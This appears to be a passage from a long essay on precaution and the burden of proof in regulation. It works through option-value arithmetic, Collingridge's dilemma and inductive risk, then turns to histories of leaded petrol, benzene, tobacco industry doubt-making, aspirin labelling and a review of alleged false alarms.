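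Suppose a road is worth 10, and the forest in its way will turn out to be worth either 0 or 16, with equal chances. On average the forest is worth 8, so building now gains 2. If the planner waits until she knows the forest's value, she will build only if it is worth 0, which gains 10 half the time, or 5 on average. Even if the delay reduces that gain by 1, waiting gains 4, compared with 2 for building now. The extra value comes from being able to decline the road if the forest turns out to be worth 16. The OECD calls this *quasi-option value*, the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

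Environmentalists have often used this argument for early protection, since an extinct species doesn't come back. But spending to comply with a rule can be irreversible too. A cannery that buys machines for a new tin lining can't get its money back if the old lining turns out to be safe. Pindyck (1990) observes in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* that most investment is irreversible, and that firms can often delay it until they know more. Bernanke (1980) argues in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* that a firm should make such an investment only when the cost of deferring it exceeds the expected value of waiting for information. The same theory can therefore support both a campaigner who wants to keep the coating out of tins and a cannery that wants to keep its current machines.

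Which consideration is stronger depends on how much of each loss can be undone. In the worked example, the 8 spent on the rule could not be recovered. Suppose instead that the regulator can repeal the rule after a perfect study and recover half of that sum. Acting first and studying afterwards then costs 5.4 on average, which is 8 for the rule plus 1 for the study, minus the 4 recovered in nine cases out of ten. Unprotected waiting costs less only if d is below 0.36, compared with 0.62 before. If the regulator could recover all of the 8, acting first would never be worse than waiting.

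A party that calls a harm or a cost "irreversible" has given only half of the comparison, because the other may also be hard to reverse. A requirement to add a warning label can be reversed at much lower cost than a requirement to rebuild a factory.

### Whether future knowledge is a reason for caution now

Expecting to learn more can justify more caution today, as in the forest example, but it can also justify less. *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) describes cases of both kinds. If a planner can pave farmland but never restore it, the prospect of better information leads her to pave less now. Spending is also irreversible, yet a person deciding how much of her wealth to spend might save less if she expects better information about investments. She can count on investing more wisely later, so she has less reason to worry about the future.

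Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, applied this to a substance that may prove toxic, with damage that depends on the total amount consumed over two periods. They compared two societies facing the same risk. One expects research to reveal more before the second period, and the other expects none. Research has two opposite effects on how much the first society should consume today:

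- It will manage the substance better later and so expects to be better off, which makes restraint today less urgent.
- Its later consumption will swing with the news, so its future is more variable, and a prudent society sets something aside against a variable future.

In the cases they could solve, the second effect is stronger only if *prudence* is more than twice *risk aversion*. If v(x) is the benefit from consuming x, risk aversion is −v″/v′, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Prudence is −v‴/v″, which measures how strongly a riskier future makes people save. For a common family of benefit functions, the condition means that the coefficient of relative risk aversion must be below 1. Published estimates of that coefficient range from 0.1 to 100.

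In a simulation with a coefficient of 0.5, today's best level of consumption fell from 10 with no learning to 4 with the most learning considered. It fell below 2 when society also had no way to remove the substance faster than it decays naturally. With a coefficient of 2, irreversibility still favoured restraint but the other effects favoured consumption, so the net effect could be either more or less consumption.

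Gollier and colleagues asked only whether the prospect of research calls for *more* caution than the same danger would without it. If prudence is less than twice risk aversion and irreversibility isn't a concern, that prospect is a reason for somewhat less restraint today, and opponents of a strict limit on a substance can fairly cite it. But society may still have excellent reasons to restrict the substance, because the danger remains.

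A regulator can more easily estimate how fast learning will happen relative to harm than judge whether waiting is prudent. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) applies this comparison to climate policy. Waiting can be best if scientists learn quickly and the climate responds slowly, but early action has an advantage if learning is slow and the climate could quickly tip into a new state.

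### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, thought that societies usually learn about a technology's harms too late. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that a society can easily change a technology in its early days but doesn't yet know what to change. By the time the harms are clear, firms, workers and cities have adapted to the technology, and controlling it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the car, whose design would have been simple to change in 1908, when nobody could foresee the air pollution.

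In the worked example, Collingridge's point means that the rule costs more after the study than before it. If the cost doubles to 16, waiting for the perfect study costs 2.6 + 10d. This is still better than an immediate rule if d is below 0.54, because the regulator imposes the rule at the higher cost only one time in ten. Waiting for the weak study costs 8.24 + 5d, which is worse than an immediate rule for every value of d. If the technology becomes so entrenched that no government would restrict it whatever the study found, the study has no value and waiting costs 11.

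Collingridge wanted governments to prefer technologies whose mistakes are quick to discover and cheap to correct, and to keep alternatives available, as Genus and Stirling (2018) explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. He didn't conclude that governments should ban whatever they cannot predict, but he distrusted projects with long lead times, very large units and specialised infrastructure. Genus and Stirling object that he says little about who should take part in these choices or how people without power would influence them.

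The dilemma is also less severe in practice than in theory. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article that tests it against forty years of regulation, finds it widespread but often manageable. Many new technologies do harm through familiar mechanisms, such as burning fuel or leaking a known pollutant, so regulators can anticipate the danger without fully understanding the product. Regulation can also work after a technology is deeply entrenched, as coal power was in the United States. Tighter limits on American coal plants helped cut the estimated annual deaths from their pollution from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010, though waiting meant that people died before the limits tightened. The article predicts the most trouble from new mechanisms of harm, from risks that depend on how people respond to a technology, and from capabilities that are broad and poorly defined.

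### What the arithmetic leaves out

The 10 per cent chance of danger was an assumption, and for a new technology nobody may have a better estimate. Suppose d is 0.3 and two experts put the chance at 5 and 30 per cent. Waiting for the perfect study without protection beats an immediate rule only if the chance is below about 18 per cent, so the experts will give opposite advice. With the interim measure in place, the perfect study is the best option for any chance between about 3 and 75 per cent, which includes both experts' estimates. If the study is weak, that range shrinks to between about 6 and 14 per cent, and both estimates fall outside it. An interim measure can therefore make up for a poor estimate of the danger, but only if a good study follows.

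Gollier and Treich add in *Precautionary principle* that people may reasonably dislike unknown odds more than known ones, which could be another reason for caution. The expected costs used here don't account for this preference.

The loss of 100 is also open to dispute. Hagiwara and colleagues valued a life at $8.8 million and an episode of restricted breathing at $50, and other values would have changed their results. Adding up the costs also hides who pays them. Suppose the manufacturer pays the whole 8 for the rule but bears only a tenth of any loss. To the manufacturer, waiting for the perfect study costs 0.8 + d, while a rule now costs 8. It will prefer to wait whatever the value of d, even if all the harm comes in the first year, and it can argue for waiting without misstating any facts.

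Finally, the example assumes that the regulator knows how often the study errs and when it will end. A manufacturer that runs the study may choose doses too low to reveal the harm, prolong the work or withhold a bad result. If the study reports harm for one in ten dangerous technologies and also for one in ten safe ones, the chance of danger is still 10 per cent after either result, and the regulator has waited a year and learned nothing. Collingridge worried about unequal funding for experts on opposing sides, fields dominated by a few authorities, and official secrecy. A campaigner who controlled the study could bias it the other way by using a test so sensitive that almost every technology fails.

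## How much proof a rule needs, and who must supply it

However good or bad the study, the regulator eventually has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough to justify a rule. Suppose the rule costs *C* and prevents a loss *L*, and the chance that the technology is dangerous is *p*. Without the rule she can expect to lose *pL* on average, and with it she loses *C* for certain. The rule is therefore the cheaper choice when *pL* > *C*, or

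*p* > *C*/*L*.

In the worked example, the rule costs $8 million and prevents a $100 million loss, so the regulator should adopt it if the chance of danger is above 8 per cent. If the rule prevented only half the loss, the threshold would be 16 per cent.

The usual legal standards match this threshold only by coincidence. "More likely than not" is the right standard if the rule costs half as much as the loss it prevents, and 95 per cent certainty is right only if the rule costs 95 per cent as much. The formula also assumes that the only alternative to the rule is doing nothing, so a regulator who can wait for a study or adopt an interim measure has to compare those options as well.

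Anyone who calls the evidence too weak is making a claim about *C* and *L*, perhaps without noticing. Suppose the experts think there is a one in three chance that the tin coating harms people, and the company's lawyer thinks this is too low for a ban. If she accepts the formula, she must believe that the ban would do more than a third as much harm as it might prevent. She could be right, but her reasons would concern canneries and food poisoning, and another experiment on rats would not test them.

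### Whether scientists can leave the threshold to others

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists face the same problem in their own work. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, he reasoned, so scientists must decide when it is strong enough to accept one, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want much more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how low a probability of an uncontrollable chain reaction the Manhattan Project scientists had required before the first atomic explosion, and whether they had even considered the matter in those terms. Philosophers call the danger of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

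Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses, rather than accept or reject them, and let other people decide what to do. Suppose tests leave a 1 per cent chance that a batch of polio vaccine contains live virus. A doctor would refuse to give it to children, but a vet might reasonably give it to pet monkeys. A scientist who calls the batch "safe" or "unsafe" will mislead one of them, whereas both can use the 1 per cent figure.

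Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 1 per cent accepts the hypothesis that the probability is 1 per cent, and needs enough evidence for that too. Jeffrey answered that scientists do not have to accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he admitted that his view required a satisfactory theory of how evidence makes a hypothesis probable, and that it differed from ordinary science, since physics textbooks state laws without attaching probabilities.

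A better answer to Jeffrey is that scientists make value judgements before they have any probability to report. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive risk and values in science*, uses studies of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, to argue that scientists should consider the consequences of error during the research itself. In the tin study, a pathologist might find some rat livers hard to classify. The coating will look more dangerous if he counts them as damaged than if he counts them as healthy. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, adds that scientists who advise governments cannot avoid such judgements in practice, partly because of the form in which they must communicate their results.

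Jeffrey's division of labour is still right for the last step. The toxicologist can report a one in three chance, and the minister can compare it with *C*/*L*. But the toxicologist should also report how much the figure would change if the doubtful livers were classified the other way. An expert committee that reports only "insufficient evidence" has chosen a threshold for the minister without telling her what it is.

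### The 1925 conference on leaded petrol

In the early 1920s, General Motors researchers discovered that adding tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking, which made more powerful cars possible. Doctors had long known that lead was poisonous. Rosner and Markowitz (1985), in *A 'Gift of God'?*, recount that a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service in October 1922 that lead dust would probably linger in busy streets. One official wanted experiments, but the head of the division that would have done them objected that they might take a year and that ordinary use would show whether there was a risk. General Motors admitted that it had no experimental data, but expected the average street to be free of detectable lead. Sales began in February 1923.

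General Motors then paid the US Bureau of Mines to test exhaust fumes. By 1924 the contract gave the Ethyl Corporation, the new company that marketed the additive, the right to approve the bureau's papers before publication. That October, tetraethyl lead killed five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey and left 35 others with tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms. New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned leaded petrol. The day after the fifth man died, the bureau published its preliminary finding that the public was in no danger, but few critics trusted it. Ethyl suspended sales on 5 May 1925, and on 20 May the Surgeon General, who headed the Public Health Service, held a conference in Washington.

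Robert Kehoe, a doctor who advised Ethyl, argued there that study should come before any rule. He said the company would stop selling leaded petrol "from that moment" if anyone showed that "an actual hazard exists", but that nobody should discard such a useful material "on the basis of opinion". A hospital director who had treated 39 of the poisoned workers wanted study before use, with the fuel off the market until someone had conclusively shown that it was not poisonous. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that almost everyone would be using the fuel before the public and the government noticed.

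Most of the public health specialists agreed with Kehoe that a ban would be unfair without definite proof. They had some reason to agree, since the men who died had handled concentrated tetraethyl lead and nobody had shown that exhaust fumes hurt anyone. But Kehoe did not say how strong the proof had to be, and most of the data came from the industry or from research it had funded. The conference asked the Surgeon General to appoint seven experts to investigate, using only public money, and to report by January if possible.

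### What 134 healthy men could show

The experts' report to the U.S. Public Health Service (1926) compared 77 men in Dayton and Cincinnati who drove on leaded petrol and 57 who handled it in garages and filling stations with 57 men who did the same jobs with unleaded fuel. It also included 61 workers from factories with a known lead hazard, to check that the study's methods could detect poisoning. The examining doctors did not know which group each man belonged to.

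Investigators found no decisive sign of lead poisoning in any of the 134 men exposed to leaded petrol, whose median exposure was about two years. Drivers who used leaded petrol excreted no more lead than drivers who used unleaded fuel. Among garage workers, 15 per cent of those who handled leaded petrol excreted lead above a certain level, compared with 6 per cent of those who did not. The committee concluded that there were "at present no good grounds" for a ban, provided that proper regulations governed the fuel's distribution and use.

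Finding no cases in 134 men is less reassuring than it sounds. If the true rate of poisoning is *r*, the chance of seeing no cases among *n* people is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *r*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *r* is small, ln(1 − *r*) is close to −*r*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For 134 men it gives 3/134, or 2.2 per cent. A fuel that poisoned one user in fifty within two years would have had about a 7 per cent chance of passing the test. It would have poisoned 20,000 out of a million such users.

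Whether such a result is good enough depends on how high the rate of harm must be for a rule to be worth its cost. The committee would have needed to examine about 30,000 men, and find them all healthy, to rule out a rate of one in 10,000. The choice of 95 per cent confidence is also a value judgement in Rudner's sense. At 99 per cent the bound becomes 4.6/*n*, or 3.4 per cent for this study. Both bounds apply only to people like those examined, who were adult men with about two years' exposure, and only to symptoms that a doctor could recognise in 1925. They do not cover children or the effects of breathing the fumes for a lifetime.

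The committee understood most of this. It warned that widespread use might create a greater hazard, and that longer exposure might cause "chronic degenerative diseases of a less obvious character". It wrote that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse" and urged the Surgeon General to ask Congress for money to continue it.

### Forty years of research by the industry

Sales resumed in 1926, and the government did not carry out the further studies. Kehoe argued that since the committee had found no immediate danger, the industry, not the public, should pay for further research. He did much of that research himself and reported no evidence of a hazard. Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, notes that the lead industry built and equipped Kehoe's laboratory, financed most of his work and paid all but a dollar a year of his salary. Kehoe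 told a Senate hearing in 1966 that his laboratory had done most of the research on lead in the general population.

In 1958 Ethyl asked the Surgeon General about raising the maximum amount of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of petrol from 3 to 4 cubic centimetres, and he appointed another committee. The U.S. Public Health Service's *Report Surgeon General's Ad Hoc Committee on Tetraethyl Lead* (1959) called it "regrettable" that nobody had done the studies recommended in 1926, and said the lack of medical data made a conclusive answer impossible. Some authorities thought Americans were already absorbing nearly as much lead as they could tolerate. The committee still accepted the increase, reasoning that the available data did not indicate a significantly greater hazard. It asked the companies to raise the amount gradually and again asked for the missing studies.

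The burden of proof decided the outcome in 1959. The industry's critics had to show harm, so the lack of research favoured adding more lead. If Ethyl had been required to show that more lead was safe, the same lack of research would have prevented the increase. Nriagu believes that the industry funded research mainly to create uncertainty, as tobacco companies did. Ethyl's control over the Bureau of Mines papers makes that easier to believe, but Kehoe's rule could have delayed a decision for decades even if every researcher had been honest.

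In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson showed that the research had also started from a false baseline. Kehoe regarded the lead commonly found in Americans as natural and harmless. Patterson estimated that Americans carried at least 100 times the natural amount, and that city air contained about 2,000 times as much lead as air had before industry. In 1926 the committee had found some lead in men with no known exposure and treated it as roughly normal. If everyone has absorbed lead, comparing drivers with their neighbours can't show how it has affected both groups. By the early 1970s, American petrol contained more than 270,000 tons of lead a year.

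### Ethyl Corp. v. EPA

The Clean Air Act of 1970 let the EPA regulate any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In November 1973 the agency ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol over five years, to an average of half a gram per gallon. Ethyl and other companies sued. A three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit struck the rule down, but the full court upheld it five to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976).

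Ethyl argued that the agency had to prove actual harm, or at least show that harm was probable. The majority answered that a hurricane can endanger a town even if it misses. Danger depends on both probability and severity, so a small chance of a great harm may count as danger, as may a large chance of a smaller one. The court wrote that the risk needed to justify regulation is "inversely proportional to the harm to be avoided". The *C*/*L* threshold implies the same relationship if the cost of the rule stays the same.

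The majority also considered cost indirectly. Another part of the same act in effect required more proof for a more disruptive rule: the EPA had to find an actual "adverse effect" before listing a pollutant. The majority thought this stricter standard reasonable because a listing forced every state to control the pollutant on a fixed timetable, whether or not the technology was ready.

The judges also explained why waiting for certainty about lead was likely to fail. The harm might take a lifetime to appear, but lead had been emitted at the levels of the time for at most 20 years. Researchers could not find an unexposed group for comparison, and people also absorbed lead from food, paint and dust. It would have been unethical to poison volunteers to speed up the research.

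Ethyl wanted the EPA to judge the lead from petrol in isolation. The court imagined a person who gets 30 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood from the air and another 30 from food. Neither amount is dangerous, but the total is. If the agency had to consider each source separately, it could regulate almost none of them. Disputes over AI's marginal risk raise a related problem about what to compare a new danger with.

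The majority held that the EPA could draw conclusions from incomplete evidence as long as it had rational grounds and was not acting on "hunches or wild guesses". The majority did not itself decide that leaded petrol was harmful. The EPA still carried the burden of proof, but to a standard it could now meet.

### Benzene

Benzene, an industrial chemical also found in petrol, can cause leukaemia. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates safety in American workplaces, lowered the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. The Synergist's *More lessons from early warnings* (2016) explains that OSHA's policy was to cut exposure to any cancer-causing substance to the lowest feasible level. Once the agency knew that benzene caused cancer, it had only to work out what level employers could achieve, and did not need to estimate how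 many workers would die at 10 parts per million.

The American Petroleum Institute, an industry association, persuaded an appeals court to block the limit, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision in 1980. Five of the nine justices voted against OSHA but did not agree on a single opinion. According to the lead opinion, the agency first had to find that existing exposure posed a "significant risk" which a lower limit would reduce. A one in a billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not qualify, but a one in a thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour might. Under this opinion, OSHA did not need scientific certainty and could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them.

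The ruling was reasonable in one respect, because a regulator who never estimates *L* may impose an expensive rule that prevents almost no harm. But most of the evidence on benzene came from workers who had been exposed to much more than 10 parts per million, so OSHA needed better data or bolder assumptions to estimate the danger at lower levels. The Synergist article objects instead that a numerical test invites "risk creep", because once a regulator accepts one death, it is hard to say why she should not accept two, or a hundred.

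Better evidence came in April 1987 with the publication of *Benzene and leukemia*, which used old air measurements to estimate how much benzene each worker in a group had been exposed to. It reported 3.37 times as many leukaemia deaths as expected, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.54 to 6.41. That September OSHA again set the limit at 1 part per million. After nine years, the agency had a stronger legal case for the same limit. Nobody could have been sure in 1978 that the limit would stay the same, because further research might have shown that low doses did little harm. The limit was still 1 part per million in December 2023, according to Public Health Watch's *The science on benzene keeps getting scarier. Industry remains in denial* (2023).

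Nicholson and Landrigan (1989), in *Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation*, estimated the deaths caused by the delay, using data on 238,000 workers in seven kinds of job and three studies of how leukaemia risk rises with exposure. They estimated that about 10,000 workers had been breathing more than 1 part per million. Assuming that risk is proportional to the level and duration of exposure, they calculated that exposure above the proposed limit between 1978 and 1987 would eventually cause 30 to 490 extra leukaemia deaths.

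These are predicted deaths, and the highest figure is 16 times the lowest. The predictions assume that harm is proportional to dose. The total could be even smaller if low doses do less harm than that, or larger if deaths from other blood diseases are included. Nicholson and Landrigan concluded that courts should accept strong evidence of a risk even when it is incomplete. Their estimate supports that advice, but it covers only the harm from delay, not what employers saved. The litigation directly accounts for only the first two of the nine years, since OSHA took another seven to issue a new rule.

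### Massachusetts v. EPA

In the lead and benzene cases, companies were trying to stop an agency from acting, but in *Massachusetts v. EPA* the agency itself did not want to act. Environmental groups petitioned the EPA in 1999 to limit greenhouse gases from new cars. The Clean Air Act required the agency to regulate car emissions if, in its judgement, they contributed to air pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". Congress had adopted this wording in 1977 to support the *Ethyl* decision. The EPA refused the petition in 2003. It said that it had no power over greenhouse gases, and that even if it had, regulation would be unwise for several reasons, including the uncertainty of climate science.

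In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled against the EPA by five votes to four. The majority held that greenhouse gases were air pollutants under the Clean Air Act, so the agency could decline to regulate them only if it found that they did not contribute to climate change, or if it gave a reasonable explanation, based on the statute, of why it could not or would not decide. "Residual uncertainty" did not meet that standard. If the uncertainty was too profound for the agency to make a reasoned judgement, it had to say so. Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, arguing that the act did not say when the agency had to make a judgement and that the state of the science was a perfectly good reason to put it off.

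The distinction between residual and profound uncertainty fits the *C*/*L* threshold. An agency that is 90 per cent sure of a serious danger is still uncertain, but it has passed the threshold for almost any affordable rule. An agency with no basis for an estimate cannot tell whether it has passed the threshold, and may have a good case for more study. The Court did not say how much evidence would be enough, and it did not order the EPA to regulate. The EPA concluded in December 2009, ten years after the petition, that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare.

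## Calls for research used to create doubt

A high standard of proof can delay a rule for years even if everyone who defends the standard is sincere. American cigarette companies, however, demanded proof in public while their own scientists were privately coming to accept the evidence. Lawsuits and leaks later exposed the companies' internal papers, so historians can compare what the industry told the public with what its people believed.

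### The Frank Statement

By the end of 1953, studies of patients had linked smoking with lung cancer, and cigarette tar had caused tumours in mice. That December, the heads of the largest American cigarette companies met the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton in New York. According to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*, the meeting led to the Tobacco Industry Research Committee (TIRC), which Hill & Knowlton ran. The firm's head, John Hill, had persuaded the companies that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it.

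The companies announced the committee on 4 January 1954 in TIRC's *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers* (1954), a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. They wrote that lung cancer had many possible causes, that the authorities did not agree on the cause, and that there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes". They promised to pay for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health". The Frank Statement contained no promise that sales would stop if someone showed a hazard, whereas DuPont and Kehoe made that promise for CFCs and leaded petrol.

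Some of the tobacco companies' calls for more research were fair in 1954. Kessler (2006), the federal judge who tried the US government's case against the companies, found in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* that the evidence of smoking's harm grew between 1953 and 1964, but that scientists reached a consensus only with the Surgeon General's report of 1964.

The research that followed was unlikely to settle the matter. TIRC's first scientific director, the geneticist Clarence Cook Little, thought heredity was central to cancer. The committee funded a good deal of respectable work on the basic biology of disease, but this work could not show whether cigarettes caused it. The committee, which became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964, also had separate "special projects", and Kessler described how the industry's lawyers took part in them. Company papers show that people in the industry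 doubted the programme's scientific value and that companies often withheld findings against smoking.

### What the companies knew

In February 1953, almost a year before the Frank Statement, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds reviewed the published research for the company and concluded that the clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In 1958 three scientists from the British tobacco industry toured American laboratories and reported that all but one of the people they met believed smoking caused lung cancer. In 1963 the chief lawyer of Brown & Williamson wrote that nicotine was addictive and that the company was therefore selling an addictive drug. Kessler concluded that before 1964 the companies had recognised the growing evidence internally while jointly denying it in public.

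The most famous document is a 1969 Brown & Williamson proposal, quoted in SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*. "Doubt is our product," its author wrote, because doubt was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. He proposed defensive text for cigarette advertisements and hoped that a controversy would give the company a chance to present "the real facts about smoking and health". He may have believed that those facts favoured his side. A 1972 memo by Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying body, is more damaging to the industry's calls for research. The memo, also quoted by SourceWatch, described a "holding strategy" of nearly twenty years that consisted of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". The strategy included encouraging scientific research as the only way to resolve the question.

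Kessler ruled in 2006 that the companies had violated racketeering law. By then they were using a different defence against lawsuits by sick smokers. *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (Medical Xpress, 2007) reports that the historian Robert Proctor summarised it as the claim that "everyone knew but no one had proof". This defence let the companies blame a smoker who started in 1962 for ignoring a danger that the industry had spent years disputing.

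### Four methods

One way tobacco companies created doubt was to fund research on other causes of lung cancer. Many of the results were true, since asbestos and air pollution do cause the disease. But finding another cause does not show that smoking is harmless, and smoking can multiply the risk from asbestos. Newspaper readers who saw a new possible cause every few months could easily conclude that scientists were still guessing.

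The companies also raised the standard of proof after each result. In the Frank Statement they dismissed the mouse experiments as inconclusive and the human statistics as equally applicable to "many other aspects" of modern life. Each objection had some force on its own, since mice are not people and smokers may differ from non-smokers in other ways. But the two kinds of evidence cover each other's weaknesses, because the experiments show that tar can cause tumours and the statistics show that human smokers get them. Anyone who rejects each kind separately is in effect demanding a controlled experiment that would give people cancer. Glantz (2011) argued in *How the tobacco industry shaped (and continues to shape) the way scientists think about evidence* that the industry had even steered the writers of official health reports towards "ever-increasing standards of proof".

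The sociologists William Freudenburg, Robert Gramling and Debra Davidson explained in 2008 why such a demand is effective. They called it a "scientific certainty" argumentation method, or SCAM. Most scientific findings are probabilistic, so if an agency can't act until the evidence for a rule is beyond dispute, opponents can defeat or postpone most rules without showing that a product is safe.

A third method was to present a minority view as half of an even split. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway traced how a few prominent physicists disputed the evidence on one hazard after another. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences, oversaw a research programme for R.J. Reynolds and later disputed the evidence on global warming. "Any evidence can be denied by parties sufficiently determined," Oreskes and Conway wrote, in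 a passage quoted by Casper and colleagues. An official body can create the same false balance by trying to be fair. When an expert committee of the US Institute of Medicine tried to hear every stakeholder on less harmful tobacco products, it treated the "health establishment" and the industry as two legitimate opposing sides, according to *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report*.

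The fourth method was to attack the quality of the data. David Michaels, an epidemiologist who later ran OSHA, described in *Doubt Is Their Product* (2008) how consultants keep reanalysing studies that threaten their clients until the effect disappears. For example, if researchers expect 30 cancers among the workers at five factories and find 45, chance alone would produce that many or more less than 1 per cent of the time. A consultant can instead analyse each factory separately, with 9 cases against an expected 6. Chance would produce 9 or more about 15 per cent of the time, so the consultant can truthfully report that no factory had a statistically significant excess.

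Procedural objections can cause even longer delays. When the EPA was assessing second-hand smoke, Philip Morris used a strategy it called "sand in the gears". The strategy delayed the assessment by two and a half years, until December 1992, according to Landman and Glantz (2009).

### Aspirin and Reye's syndrome

Reye's syndrome is a rare illness that damages the liver and makes the brain swell, usually in children recovering from flu or chickenpox. About three in ten American children with reported cases died. From 1980, studies by state health departments suggested that aspirin was involved. In Ohio, 97 per cent of the children with the syndrome had taken it, compared with 71 per cent of children who had a similar illness but did not develop the syndrome.

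The studies had weaknesses, and a better one was worth doing. Parents of a gravely ill child may remember every pill they gave, and children with worse fevers may get more aspirin. But a warning label is cheap, and parents could use paracetamol instead, so under the *C*/*L* threshold even a modest chance that aspirin was to blame would have justified a label. A committee of American paediatricians reached much the same view in 1982. Hansard (1986), the record of debates in the British Parliament, quotes the committee's advice against aspirin, which was given "with less than absolute proof" and meant to stand until contradictory information appeared.

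The campaign group Public Citizen (1982) petitioned for a label in March of that year. On 4 June the US health secretary, Richard Schweiker, said the evidence justified one. The Los Angeles Times' *Aspirin-Reye's Chronology* (1987) describes what happened next. The Aspirin Foundation, an industry association, took its case to the White House budget office. An official there consulted an outside scientist and told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), "You have not made your case." On 18 November Schweiker withdrew the proposal as premature. In 1983, after meeting with the foundation, the FDA put 470,000 warning pamphlets into storage and wrote a new version. The original said the apparent link "cannot be ignored", while the new version said "some experts" questioned the studies.

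A government study began to produce results in late 1984. In January 1985 Schweiker's successor asked manufacturers to add warnings voluntarily. Some did so promptly, but the foundation's eight large suppliers took until the end of August to relabel everything, and their labels did not mention Reye's syndrome. The FDA required a specific warning from 30 May 1986, nearly four years after Schweiker first proposed it.

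The main study was supposed to collect at least 100 cases, and perhaps 200, but its overseers decided to publish after 27. Of these, 26 had taken aspirin, compared with 38 per cent of the comparison children. If aspirin had made no difference, the chance of such a result would have been far below one in a million. The foundation's president, Joseph White, wanted the government to continue to 200 cases. The study's chief researcher thought that even 100 would take at least six years, partly because parents were giving up aspirin and the disease was disappearing. More cases could not have corrected the most likely remaining errors, since parents' memories would be no better in a study of 200. White asked, "Who cares how long it takes if the public is going to be protected?" This was a good point because a label was in force by then, but it would not have applied in 1982, when there was no label.

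It is harder to say how many children died because of the delay than campaigners sometimes suggest. Public Citizen told Congress, while arguing for a labelling law, that more than 610 children had developed the syndrome since the beginning of 1982 and that 175 of them had died. A label would not have saved all of them. Some fell ill before Schweiker could have acted, a few had not taken aspirin, and some parents would have missed the warning. But doctors reported cases voluntarily and must have missed some, and more children died after this count, before the label arrived in 1986.

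Many parents also learned of the risk without a warning label. Reported cases fell from 555 in 1980 to no more than 36 a year from 1987, and *National patterns of aspirin use and Reye syndrome reporting* documents a sharp fall in purchases of children's aspirin before 1986. Soumerai, Ross-Degnan and Kahn (1992) give the news media a central role in that change. The delay still caused deaths, probably dozens at least, but crediting the label with the whole decline would exaggerate the number.

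### Cases chosen for their endings

The tobacco and aspirin cases show that companies can use calls for research to delay rules on dangerous products, but not that every product whose maker calls for research is dangerous. Writers on manufactured doubt have mostly picked cases in which the hazard turned out to be real, so their examples were unlikely to include a company that asked for more study and was right.

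Suppose regulators suspect 100 products, of which 40 are dangerous. Manufacturers have a commercial reason to ask for more study either way, and in this example they do so for 38 of the 40 dangerous products and 54 of the 60 safe ones. Of the 92 products whose makers asked for study, 41 per cent are dangerous, hardly more than the 40 per cent among all the suspected products. A regulator in this example therefore learns almost nothing from the request about whether a product is dangerous. A historian who studies only the dangerous products, however, will find the request in 95 per cent of cases and may mistake it for a warning sign.

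A sample of alarms is fairer if someone listed them before knowing how they would turn out. The sociologist Allan Mazur used 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971, which an earlier researcher had collected by 1977. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book, Mazur judged that 18 were valid warnings and 13 were not. Warnings were more often right if they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than from a government agent or a campaign group. The amount of publicity made no difference. Thirty-one cases are few, and controversies that reached the news may not resemble the ones regulators handle quietly, but 13 false alarms out of 31 is a substantial share.

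### The review of 88 alleged false alarms

Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner tried to find out how often precaution goes wrong in "The precautionary principle and false alarms", a chapter of the European Environment Agency's 2013 report *Late lessons from early warnings*. From books, websites and interviews, they gathered 88 cases that somebody had called an unnecessary regulation or scare. They counted a case as a regulatory false positive only if a government had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", which they set at 67 per cent or more, that the risk did not exist. They classified the cases as follows.

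| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only one of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
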